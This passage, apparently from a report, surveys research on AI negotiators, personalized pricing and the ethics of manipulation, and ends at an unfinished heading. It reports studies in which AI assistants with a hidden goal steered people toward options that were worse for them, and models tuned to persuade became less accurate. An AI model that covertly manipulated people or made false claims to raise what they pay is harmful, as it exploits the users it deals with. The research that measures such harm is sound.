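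*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones as mixed. The experiments differ in what they ask people to do, which may account for some of the disagreement. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 480 participants, responders could choose whom to bargain with, and many preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money. Someone may dislike bargaining with a machine and still accept its offer once bargaining begins, particularly if a shop provides no alternative.

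The results from Garvey and colleagues suggest a tactic that doesn't require a model of the individual customer. A company could have software deliver the high price to reduce resentment, and a human deliver the discount to increase gratitude. It is unclear whether this would raise profits in a long negotiation, since customers might come to see the software and the salesperson as one counterpart.

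People may also defer to a machine because they think it knows more. Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, ran five studies of negotiations between consumers and businesses, between businesses, and between individuals. Participants made smaller adjustments in their counteroffers to an algorithm than to a person, because they believed the algorithm was precise and had comprehensive information about the market.

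In an invented example, a seller asks 100 for a used bicycle. A buyer might counter with 80 if a person named that price, but with 88 if an algorithm did. If both bargains end at the midpoint, the buyer pays the person 90 and the algorithm 94. The algorithm gets 4 more without using any information about the buyer, and would do so even if its asking price were a guess.

The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, so a tactic that relied on it would tend to take more from poorer people. Casting doubt on whether the algorithm was infallible reduced this difference. According to Fu and colleagues, the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and people spending their own money might push back harder. Still, this is one of the few findings about AI bargaining that show both who is more vulnerable and something that helps them.

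### Negotiating contracts with a language model

Business negotiations involve more than dividing a fixed sum. In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with a language model acting as their supplier. According to Fu and colleagues, the results in most conditions resembled those from earlier studies of people bargaining with each other.

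The exception was when the retailer bore the inventory risk of paying for stock it might not sell, and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The language model then secured higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus. Skilful persuasion cannot explain this, because the two sides could not converse freely. The model may have valued uncertain contracts more consistently than people do, or people may have found it harder to defend themselves with numbers alone.

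Liang and Xu add that the supplier in the same experiment needed outside guidance on its reservation profit, the lowest profit it should accept, to behave stably. A company could easily provide that figure in practice, but the supplier's need for it gives some reason to doubt that it has superhuman insight into someone else's limit.

Chen and Huang's supplier did about as well as people usually do, but a company can change how its agent behaves with a few lines of instructions. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators. The participants acted as suppliers and bargained with a buyer built on ChatGPT. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when told to compete than when told to collaborate.

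Suppliers trusted the collaborative version more, were more satisfied and were keener to deal with it again. When they faced the competitive version, they tended to copy its style, using more insistent and intimidating language. A buyer who needs the supplier next year might therefore lose some of what the competitive version gained, though the experiments measured only how much suppliers wanted to deal again, not whether they did.

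Experiments by Herold and colleagues show that an agent can get more from people without inferring anything unusual about them. Telling it to press for a better deal may be enough. The experiments compared two versions of a chatbot, so they do not show how either compares with an experienced human buyer.

### Humans and AI at separate tables

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then ran the same games with groups made up entirely of language models or entirely of Bayesian agents. No person bargained with an AI, although the title suggests a direct contest.

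Each player started with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as two green chips for three red ones, and either of the other two players could accept it. The researchers paid people according to how much their chips gained in value.

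The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that explicitly modeled the other players. Each kept a list of the values that other players might place on the chips, and crossed off those that did not fit the players' behavior. Suppose an agent offers one green chip for one red, and a player who has red chips refuses. The agent concludes that a red chip is worth at least 50 cents to that player, and drops every lower value. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance of a refusal.

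The groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. In the three-colour game, people and the best language model did about equally well, at 59% and 62%. Both language models date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them.

These results do not show that the Bayesian agents would beat people. The score is a group's total gain, so it measures how many worthwhile trades the players found, not how much one player could win from another. The agents also assumed that others would accept any swap that left them better off, which was exactly right when they traded with copies of themselves, because the copies followed the same rule.

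An agent would probably be wrong to assume that people refuse a trade only because of what the chips are worth to them. People usually proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, and many described fairness or cooperation as part of their strategy. The Bayesian agents tended to ask for more chips than they gave, and other agents often refused these trades. A person might refuse one out of annoyance, and the agent would then infer that the person valued the chips it asked for more than they really did. If an agent modeled only what things are worth to people, these errors would add up with each such refusal.

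The language models, by contrast, often gave away too much, offering several chips for one, sometimes as many as five. Other models usually accepted. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who discover this may bargain more aggressively. The lower offers Osaka students made to GPT-5.4 are consistent with this, although those students may instead have cared less about a machine's share.

### Suppliers and shoppers outside the laboratory

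Companies already use AI to bargain with people, but the public evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence from experiments. Walmart has used automated negotiation software from Pactum with thousands of smaller suppliers, whose contracts human buyers rarely have time to negotiate. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table* cites an estimate by the supply-chain researchers Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. The language models in Pactum's system analyse the current request and earlier ones like it, but do not invent new contract clauses.

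According to company figures repeated by Sourcing Sense, a procurement website, 68% of the suppliers approached reached a deal with Walmart's bot, and 75% preferred negotiating with it to negotiating with a person. These figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and the 68% does not measure how much suppliers conceded. The preference may also reflect convenience, since suppliers can answer a bot at any hour.

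Without the bot, many of these suppliers would have received a purchase order with fixed terms and no chance to negotiate. A supplier who can now trade a small discount for faster payment may be better off, while one who used to get a decent fixed price may lose part of it. To show which happens more often, Walmart would have to offer the bot to randomly chosen suppliers and publish the terms that suppliers with and without it received.

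AI negotiators are already used at scale, though they have not been shown to be more skilled than people, and their use is likely to spread. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports the research firm Gartner's prediction that by 2027 half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts.

Shoppers can meet similar software in Nibble's chatbot, which haggles with customers on retailers' websites. The company says 85% of customers prefer it, across more than a million negotiations, and Sourcing Sense repeats the figure. One customer who used the bot to get money off a mattress told Fortune (2024) that it was surprisingly easy. The customer expected people to start sharing guides on how to get the best price, and doubted that the arrangement could last.

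Nibble's founders told Fortune that the bot lets a shop avoid giving everyone the same discount. Digital Commerce 360 gives the example of Industry West, a furniture retailer, which could authorise the bot to go as low as its holiday sale price weeks before the sale. Only customers who negotiated could get that price early.

This arrangement sorts customers by how willing they are to haggle, as a seller does by starting high and coming down. If guides to beating the bot become common, most customers will pay the lower price, and those who have not read them will pay more.

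Better field evidence may come from Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a randomised experiment there on how AI assistance affects bargaining between real users. Unlike company figures, such a trial could separate the effect of the software from the habits of the people who choose to use it.

### Arguments tailored to the person

An AI can adapt both its price and its words to the person it bargains with. The largest experiments on adapting words concern political and social opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and co-authors (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either a person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation.

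When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When one of the two was more persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Participants recognised that they were debating an AI in roughly three cases out of four, so its advantage did not depend on passing for human. However, it is harder to notice that an AI has chosen an argument because of one's age or politics than to recognise that it is an AI.

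GPT-4's clear lead with personal data and unclear lead without it do not by themselves show that the data makes AI far more persuasive, although the result is often read that way. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested personalisation with many more participants. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political issues, and personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in their opinions.

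Other methods had larger effects. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked particularly well, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. People bargaining with an AI may therefore be more at risk from many confident claims about the market, some of them false, than from a message tailored to their personality.

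Changing a political opinion costs no money, unlike making a purchase. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and co-authors (2025) studied choices closer to shopping. They asked 233 people to rate several options, including products they might buy, and then discuss the choice with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal of steering people towards an option that was worse for them.

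In the financial scenarios, about 62% of people with a manipulative assistant shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% with a neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made it no more effective. The choices were hypothetical, which may have made people easier to persuade, but the gap is large. The participants had turned to the assistant for advice, whereas a person bargaining with an AI at least knows that it represents the other side.

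People can also fail to notice that they have done badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded on behalf of the company's employees, and those with weaker agents got worse results without realising it. Someone who bargains in person has more information for judging the result, but still rarely learns what the other side would have accepted.

### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these experiments or field reports compares how accurately an AI and skilled human negotiators estimate people's limits. Some record offers, prices and profits, and others record trust or changes of opinion. Shah and colleagues, who compared language models with people in a house sale, looked at the offers each group made, not at their estimates of the other side. Fu and colleagues asked students to predict behaviour before the game. Students in the AI groups expected more generous opening offers,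 from both people and the AI, than they later saw, but they were novices predicting how players in general would behave.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give each buyer a private maximum price and record the buyers bargaining. A language model and a group of experienced negotiators would watch the same recordings, paused at several points, and estimate the maximum at each one. The researchers would then compare their errors. To find out whether a better estimate leads to better terms, they could randomly choose which estimate to give a seller who finishes the bargain.

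Assigned limits would make scoring easy but leave out people who are unsure what they would pay. To include them, the researchers could use real goods and a method economists devised to measure the most someone would pay. The buyer names that amount, the researchers draw a price at random, and the buyer gets the item at that price if it is no higher than the amount named. Overstating or understating brings no advantage, because the amount named affects only whether the buyer gets the item, not the price.

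## Personalized pricing

In personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, a company uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. It can act on a prediction of the customer's limit without bargaining. Because it has no offers or replies to learn from, it has to build its counterpart model from what it already knows about the customer or can observe while they browse.

### From data to a price

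Personalized pricing can rely on ordinary data. Hedges (2026), a former chief data officer at Visa, lists the usual kinds in *Your Data, Their Profit*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. They include a shopper's location, device, past purchases, time spent on each page and items left in the cart. A shopper who opens many product pages in one session is probably comparing prices, and one who searches for an exact model may need it soon.

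A statistical model then estimates the chance that this customer would buy at each possible price. The chance of buying at 60 is the chance that the customer's limit, or willingness to pay, is at least 60. The company multiplies each chance by the profit from a sale at that price and chooses the price with the highest result. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and the model makes these estimates for two shoppers.

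| Price | Shopper comparing prices: chance of buying | Average profit | Shopper in a hurry: chance of buying | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 12 | 90% | 18 |
| 60 | 25% | 10 | 80% | 32 |
| 80 | 10% | 6 | 60% | 36 |

A seller shows a price of 40 to one shopper and 80 to another. It could charge them the same amounts by listing the item at 80 for everyone and sending the first shopper a half-off coupon, which would probably cause less resentment.

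To estimate these chances, a company usually needs to see how people respond to different prices. The simplest way is to show two randomly chosen groups different prices. Hedges also describes a faster method, the multi-armed bandit, which moves customers towards the more profitable price while the test is still running. A contextual bandit also takes each customer's data into account, which turns the test into personalized pricing.

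A purely random price test differs from personalized pricing because chance decides who sees which price. Dynamic pricing changes the price for everyone, as when umbrellas cost more in the rain. A customer who finds that a friend saw a lower price usually can't tell which of these practices caused it. A company could also disguise one as another. *Discreet Personalized Pricing* (Shiller, 2022) describes a seller that tailors its posted price to the arriving customer and then leaves it unchanged for a while, so that it looks like an ordinary price change. Pricing algorithms might arrive at this strategy without anyone intending it.

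### Netflix and the value of browsing data

*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) gives an early estimate of what browsing data could be worth, using the example of Netflix in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post. The study used machine learning to predict who subscribed to Netflix from records of 61,312 computer users, including their demographics and how often they visited each of 4,788 websites. Visitors to Amazon and Wikipedia, for example, were more likely to be subscribers.

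Netflix's prices did not change during the year, so the records could not show how customers would respond to a higher price. Shiller therefore assumed that Netflix had chosen its usual markup to maximise profit, and worked out from this how sensitive customers must have been to price. The result was about the same if the most profitable prices were twice what Netflix charged.

In the simulation, prices based on all the data, including browsing data, raised profit by 14.6%, while prices based on demographics alone raised it by 0.3%. The published version, Shiller (2020), gives 13% and 0.25%. Even the larger gain was fairly small in money. Netflix's total profit in the study was about $65 million on revenue of $997 million, so 14.6% is about $9.5 million, or 1% of revenue.

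The median user would have paid 4% less than the standard price. One user in a hundred would have paid at least 17% more, and the user with the highest estimated value would have paid 63% more. Most people therefore gained a few cents, but a small number lost enough to reduce customers' total surplus by 1.8%. Netflix could have raised its profit by 3.7% even if it had used the data only to offer discounts from the standard price.

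### ZipRecruiter's experiment

Netflix never charged those prices, but ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs, tried personalized prices on real customers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two experiments from 2015. In the first, 7,867 prospective customers each received a randomly chosen monthly price between $19 and $399. The usual price was $99. When they registered, these employers had answered questions about things like their location, the job and the benefits they offered. Dubé and Misra used the answers and the purchases to estimate how likely each employer was to buy at any given price.

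Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue was nearly all profit. The model predicted that the best single price, $327, would raise revenue by 55%. Personalized prices would add another 19%, but they ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter were higher than any price in the experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499, partly because customers might resent it. With that cap, the predicted gain over the best single price fell to 8%.

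The second experiment tested these predictions on about 5,300 new customers, all of them smaller businesses.

| Monthly price | Share who bought | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Most of the improvement came from raising the price for everyone. Personalized prices earned 10% more than the single price of $249, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The results were close to the model's predictions, which is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation.

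Dubé and Misra report that over 60% of customers benefit from personalized pricing, but that figure depends heavily on the price used for comparison. In their model, 63% of the personalized prices were below $327, the most profitable single price, which ZipRecruiter never adopted. All of them were above the $99 it had been charging. Customers' total surplus under the capped prices was 2% lower than at $327 and 11% lower than at $249, which became the company's standard price soon afterwards. Without the cap, it was 25% lower than at $327. Dubé and Misra use $327 because they expect a company to find its most profitable single price eventually. That is reasonable as economics, but a customer whose bill had just risen from $99 would still have felt worse off.

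The lower prices tended to go to smaller employers that offered fewer benefits. Employers who were likely to pay more typically had about 20 staff, compared with 10 for the others. All the employers had supplied the data themselves, and they might have answered differently if they had known their answers affected the price.

The model's estimates of customers' limits were still far from exact. Even without the cap, personalized prices would have earned only about 30% of the profit available to a seller who knew every customer's limit. The experiment did not include human salespeople, so it doesn't show whether the model predicted limits better than they could.

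### Why some information helps buyers

A seller's partial knowledge of buyers' limits can help buyers or hurt them. In the earlier example of a single seller, buyers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the item costs the seller 20. Suppose the seller's data reveal only whether each buyer's limit is above 60. The most profitable price for buyers above 60 is still 60, but for everyone else it is 40. Buyers with limits between 40 and 60 can now afford the item, and nobody pays more than before.

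If the data instead reveal whether a limit is above 80, the seller charges 80 to those above it and 50 to the rest.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Lost in missed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 60 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Whether the limit is above 60 | 60 or 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Whether the limit is above 80 | 80 or 50 | 21 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
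| Every limit exactly | Each buyer's limit | 32 | 0 | 0 |

With the dividing line at 80, 30% of all buyers gain because they pay less or can buy for the first time. Another 20% lose 20 each, and their total loss is larger than the total gain. The number of people who get a lower price is therefore a poor guide to whether buyers as a group are better off, as ZipRecruiter's figures also suggest.

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann and colleagues worked out every way the gains from trade could be divided when the seller has partial knowledge of buyers. Buyers' surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. The seller can't earn less than the best single price would bring, which is 16 in this example, because it can always ignore the data. And the two sides together can't get more than the whole available gain, which is 32. Any division within these three limits is possible.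 At one extreme, buyers get 16, twice what the single price leaves them. At another, they get nothing and the seller still earns only 16, so half of the possible gain is lost.

A smaller example shows how information can help buyers this much. Suppose 8 buyers have a limit of 100, 4 have a limit of 60, and the item again costs the seller 20. A single price of 100 earns the seller a profit of 640, while a price of 60 earns 480, so the seller charges 100 and the 4 low-limit buyers don't buy.

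Now someone sorts the buyers into two groups and tells the seller only which group each buyer is in. One group has all 4 low-limit buyers and 4 high-limit buyers, and the other has the remaining 4 high-limit buyers. In the mixed group, prices of 60 and 100 both earn 320, so the seller loses nothing by charging 60. In the other group it charges 100 and earns another 320. The seller's total is still 640, but everyone now buys, and the 4 high-limit buyers in the mixed group save 40 each. Moving one of those 4 into the other group would make 60 the more profitable price in the mixed group, and the buyers would still gain 120 in total. Bergemann and colleagues extend this method to any number of different limits.

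In *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’*, Kuwahara (2026) found counterexamples to one technical claim in the original paper, that a sorting that relies on random prices can always be replaced by one with a fixed price for each group. Kuwahara also proposes a new definition to resolve the problem.

Oddly, the helpful sorting makes people with the same limit pay different prices. It also needs someone to choose it for the buyers' benefit, such as a platform that controls the data and wants to keep its customers happy. A seller would choose differently. If the seller whose buyers have limits from 0 to 100 could divide them at any single point, it would choose about 73. It would then earn 21.3 and leave buyers with 7.1, a little less than they would get if the seller had no data.

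ZipRecruiter's data support the same conclusion. Dubé and Misra calculated the most profitable prices for 62 combinations of the information that employers had given the company. Every combination left employers with less total surplus than the most profitable single price did. But employers did worse when prices depended only on the benefits they offered than when prices also depended on the type of company and the number of jobs advertised. A rule that removes only some kinds of data could therefore hurt the employers it is meant to protect.

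### What competition changes

All of this assumes that buyers can buy from only one seller. Suppose that two sellers, A and B, offer similar items that each cost 20 to supply. Every buyer wants one and would pay well over 100 for either, but prefers one seller's version. Some would pay up to 40 extra for A's, others up to 40 extra for B's, and preferences are spread evenly between these extremes. If each seller has to post a single price, both end up charging 60.

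If both sellers know every buyer's preference, they compete for each buyer separately. To win a buyer who would pay 10 extra for A's version, B will charge as little as 20, so A can charge at most 30. Prices now range from 20 to 60, with an average of 40, and the sellers' combined profit falls by half. Each seller would like to use its data, but both would earn more if neither did. In an interview with Brandeis University (Cardillo, 2025, *Buyer beware*), Shiller calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma and gives it as a reason personalized pricing might benefit consumers.

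The benefit shrinks if only A has the data. If B posts its price first, its best choice is 40, and A then charges up to 80 to the buyers who like its version most. A earns more than twice what it would if B had the data too. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), by a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, cites research by Rhodes and Zhou that also links unequal access to data with higher profits and worse results for consumers. The effect on consumers therefore depends partly on whether a large platform's rivals can predict its customers' behaviour as well as it can.

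### What companies are known to do

Showing that companies could set individual prices is much easier than showing that they do. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered eight firms that advertise pricing tools, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to describe their products. The FTC released initial findings in January 2025. According to a summary of them by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), retailers could tailor prices using a person's location, demographics, and browsing and shopping history. Putting an item in a cart without buying it, or sorting a page by lowest price first, could count as a sign of financial sensitivity.

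*Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, a briefing by two consumer and privacy groups (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), reports that the firms' clients included 250 companies. Owens (2026), who heads the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens* that the firms also said they could raise revenue by 2% to 5%. The revenue figure is a sales claim, and a client may use such tools to adjust prices for everyone. The findings therefore show that the tools exist and have many buyers, but not how many shoppers pay a price set for them personally. Two of the FTC's commissioners, including its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposed releasing the findings, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*.

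The clearest evidence of personalized pricing comes from companies' own notices. New York now requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Geoghegan and colleagues report that, under this law, the Washington Post told readers it used their data to set subscription prices. Target's website shows a similar notice to shoppers who click on an icon next to the price. But the required wording doesn't reveal which data a company used or how much the data affected the price.

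There is also good evidence that prices have depended on a customer's location. A Minnesota television station found that prices in Target's app jumped when a customer reached the store, presumably because someone already there is less likely to shop elsewhere. Seven Californian district attorneys sued Target in 2022, alleging increases of as much as $100. According to Hepner, Target settled before a court could rule on whether the practice was legal. Location is fairly crude personal data, but it can be enough to show that someone has few alternatives.

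#### Instacart and the ride-hailing apps

The best-known recent case is weaker evidence of personalized pricing than many accounts suggest. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported that shoppers using Instacart, a grocery-delivery service, saw different prices for the same items at the same time. Prices differed for nearly three-quarters of the items tested, and some were as much as 23% higher than others. Instacart, which ended its price tests later that month, replied that they were random and did not use individual customers' data. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who strongly criticize the practice, also describe the tests as randomized.

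If so, Instacart was experimenting on its customers without predicting what any of them would pay. The investigators estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. But some people see the lower price in a random test, so this figure doesn't measure shoppers' average loss. The tests could still help a company learn how to personalize prices later. Instacart also holds a patent on calculating a shopper's sensitivity to price from data about their behaviour, including data from sensors on shopping carts.

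In June 2026, Consumer Reports published a similar test of Uber and Lyft. Volunteers requested identical rides at the same time on 30 routes, and the prices on every route fell into at least two clearly different groups. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices. The typical gap between the lowest and highest groups on a route was about 50%. The companies attribute the differences to market conditions and deny that they depend on personal data. Supply and demand alone can't easily explain such large gaps between simultaneous requests, but random price tests could also produce them. To find out whether personal data affects prices, investigators would have to change one detail of a customer's profile at a time and see whether the price consistently changes with it.

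#### Airlines, patents and estimates of the cost

The evidence about airlines is thinner. Delta announced that it aimed to have AI set 20% of its prices by the end of 2025. After a backlash, it said it would not use AI to set individual prices, but Geoghegan and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out pricing by group. When a customer complained about a higher fare, a JetBlue customer-service agent suggested clearing their browsing history, which many people took as an admission of personalized pricing. But customer-service staff may not know how their company sets its fares.

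Patents show what companies have considered. Hedges counted 3,143 US patent applications from 23 large companies between 2015 and 2025 for ways to collect customer data, forecast demand or set prices and discounts. One IBM patent describes monitoring people's online communications to see how much they know about a product's price, then adjusting the price they see to match. Companies patent many things they never use, so the number of applications is weak evidence of current prices.

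Hedges also told the Senate in August 2026 that these practices cost the average American household about $1,800 a year. Nobody has measured the effect across the economy, so Hedges assumed that prices were typically 3% to 12% higher in the affected categories and applied that assumption to spending data. The calculation also treats personalized pricing as raising prices for everyone, whereas the studies of Netflix and ZipRecruiter found that it would lower them for many customers compared with the most profitable single price.

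Better evidence may come from an inquiry that the FTC (2026) opened on October 28. The agency ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, and the inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The inquiry also covers pay. Ferguson said that people deserve to know whether companies use personal data to find the lowest pay a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Gig workers sell their labour, so this would be the same prediction applied to a seller's limit.

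### The case for personalized prices

Companies that set individual prices usually describe them as discounts, and economists have long pointed out that some of these are popular, such as cheaper cinema tickets for students and pensioners. A company that has to charge everyone the same price may set one that poorer customers can't afford, as in the example where the seller posted a price of 60. Shiller argues in the Brandeis interview that a complete ban on personalized pricing would take away these lower prices, and that limits on how far prices can vary might lead companies to cut their deepest discounts.

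This defence is strongest when the people with lower limits are also poorer. That was roughly true of ZipRecruiter's customers, but a limit depends on alternatives as well as income. In 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that Staples, an office-supplies chain, often charged more online to people who lived further from its competitors. The average income was about $48,700 in areas shown the higher price, compared with $59,900 in areas shown the discount. Shiller gives the example of a single mother with two jobs, whom an algorithm might charge more because she has no time to compare prices. So we can't assume that personalized pricing gives poorer people lower prices.

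### A bargain the buyer may not see

Personalized prices are much older than computers. Owens notes that buyers and sellers haggled over each sale for thousands of years, and that fixed price tags became common only in the nineteenth century, partly because Quakers considered haggling unfair. Using data to personalize prices can be seen as a return to the older practice, except that buyers usually can't make a counteroffer to a personalized price on a website.

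This makes a big difference to the price. The earlier buyer, whose limit was 100, paid 60 when the gain was split evenly. A personalized price could be 99, and the buyer could only pay it or leave. Some websites offer a discount to people who abandon a full cart, so leaving can work as a kind of counteroffer, but buyers who don't know about this pay the first price.

Personalized pricing also makes it harder for buyers to hide the most they would pay. Someone who haggles can start with a low offer, but in Shiller's simulation, Netflix would have charged more to people who visited Wikipedia. Hardly anyone would guess this, and few would stop using Wikipedia to get a lower price.

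People's willingness to refuse insulting offers also protects them less here, because someone who sees only their own price can't tell that it is unusual. In an example from Hepner's testimony, a customer pays $15 and assumes that is the normal price, while others pay anything from $12 to $18. Companies limit their prices when they expect customers to find out, as ZipRecruiter did with its $499 cap. This restraint depends on customers comparing prices or reading about the practice in the news.

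## When tailoring an offer becomes manipulation

Predicting what someone will pay is different from changing it, although critics often describe personalized prices as manipulative. Suppose a seller works out that a buyer would pay up to 80 for a bicycle, and asks 79. The buyer gains only 1, but the seller has not interfered with the buyer's judgement of what the bicycle is worth. Another seller falsely tells the same buyer that the price will double at midnight. The buyer panics, becomes willing to pay 100 and buys the bicycle for 99. They believe they have gained 1, but they have paid 19 more than the most they would have paid had they known the truth.

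The first seller found the buyer's limit, while the second raised it. If the limit matches what the item is really worth to the buyer, a seller who finds it can take nearly all of the buyer's gain, but can't leave them worse off than if they had walked away. A seller who raises the limit above that value can leave the buyer worse off, because the buyer may then pay more than the item is worth to them.

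Moving a limit isn't always wrong, however. A seller who truthfully points out that the bicycle has new brakes may also raise the buyer's limit to 100, and the buyer is then right to pay more.

Sellers can also get a higher price by changing what the buyer believes about the seller's limit, without changing the buyer's own limit. A buyer with a limit of 80 who thinks the seller would take 40 will probably hold out for a lower price. If they think the seller needs 75, they may settle for 76. Much ordinary bluffing works this way.

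### When the limit contains a mistake

The distinction between finding a person's limit and moving it is less clear when the limit already rests on a mistake. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that willingness to pay depends on people's mistakes as well as their preferences. Two people may enjoy a health club equally and both end up going once a month, but if one of them expects to go every week, that person will pay more for a membership.

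Bar-Gill's other main example is a credit card with an annual fee of $50 and a charge of $25 for each late payment. A customer who will pay late twice will pay $100 for the card, so if it is worth $60 to them, they should refuse it. But if they expect never to pay late, they will think it costs only $50, take it and lose $40.

If a seller uses software to predict the most a customer will pay and charges close to that limit, the customer pays for any overestimate of the product's value, even if the seller doesn't know how much of the limit comes from that mistake. Suppose a health club membership costs the club 20 a month to provide and is worth 30 to a customer who thinks it is worth 60. At a posted price of 25, the customer still gains 5. If the club predicts the customer's limit and charges 59, the customer loses 29.

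Personalized pricing can also lose its usual economic defence, which is that a seller who charges each buyer their full limit at least makes every worthwhile sale. That holds when limits are accurate, but Bar-Gill shows that when people overestimate what they are buying, some sales go through even though the item costs more to supply than it is worth to the buyer. If the membership cost the club 20 to supply and was really worth only 10 to a customer who paid 39 for it, the club would gain 19 and the customer would lose 29, so the sale would destroy 10 of value.

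People can also underestimate what something is worth, so a price based on the most they would pay may leave them with a real gain. Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common, because sellers have good reason to encourage them. But a competitor may point out the mistake, and customers with limited budgets can't overspend on everything.

The health club that charged 59 only found a limit, but it left the customer worse off than if there had been no deal. The club did not cause the customer's mistake and may not have known about it. Whether it manipulated the customer depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

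### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Most would accept manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, for example.

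#### Hidden influence

In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence on people's decisions that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits many worries about online selling, since people can't guard against an influence they don't notice.

The main objection to this account is that some manipulation is obvious. People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a case in which an employee is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion and openly tempts them to drink so as to win it. Klenk also objects that the account makes a seller's conduct depend on how alert the buyer is. Under the account, a salesperson's appeal to a car buyer's pride counts as manipulation only if the buyer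 fails to see through it.

Defenders can answer the second objection by saying that trying to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulation. Their answer to the first is less convincing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But the recovering alcoholic was given no good reason to drink and could still have refused, so neither label fits well.

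The account may also be too broad for bargaining. Sellers rarely explain how they set a price, and buyers may not know how a pricing system works, how a company trained it or even that it exists. If ignorance of any of these were enough, almost every algorithmic price would be manipulative. A more plausible version would require the seller to hide something that buyers reasonably assume isn't happening. For example, buyers expect a seller to want more money, but they may not expect a chatbot to wait until they are tired.

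#### Bypassing reason

Another definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken strictly, this leaves out most of what people call manipulation, because someone who gives in to flattery or guilt still thinks about what to do. But if the definition includes every influence that isn't rational, it covers too much. Graphic smoking warnings would count, as would dressing smartly for an interview and, because of anchoring, almost any high opening price.

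Some philosophers now argue that manipulation interferes with people's ability to respond to their reasons. On Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator uses someone's reasoning against them rather than switching it off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is deciding which kind of reasons count. A buyer may have reasons to get a low price, finish quickly and treat the seller fairly, and a tactic can help the buyer act on one of these while making it harder to act on another.

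#### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

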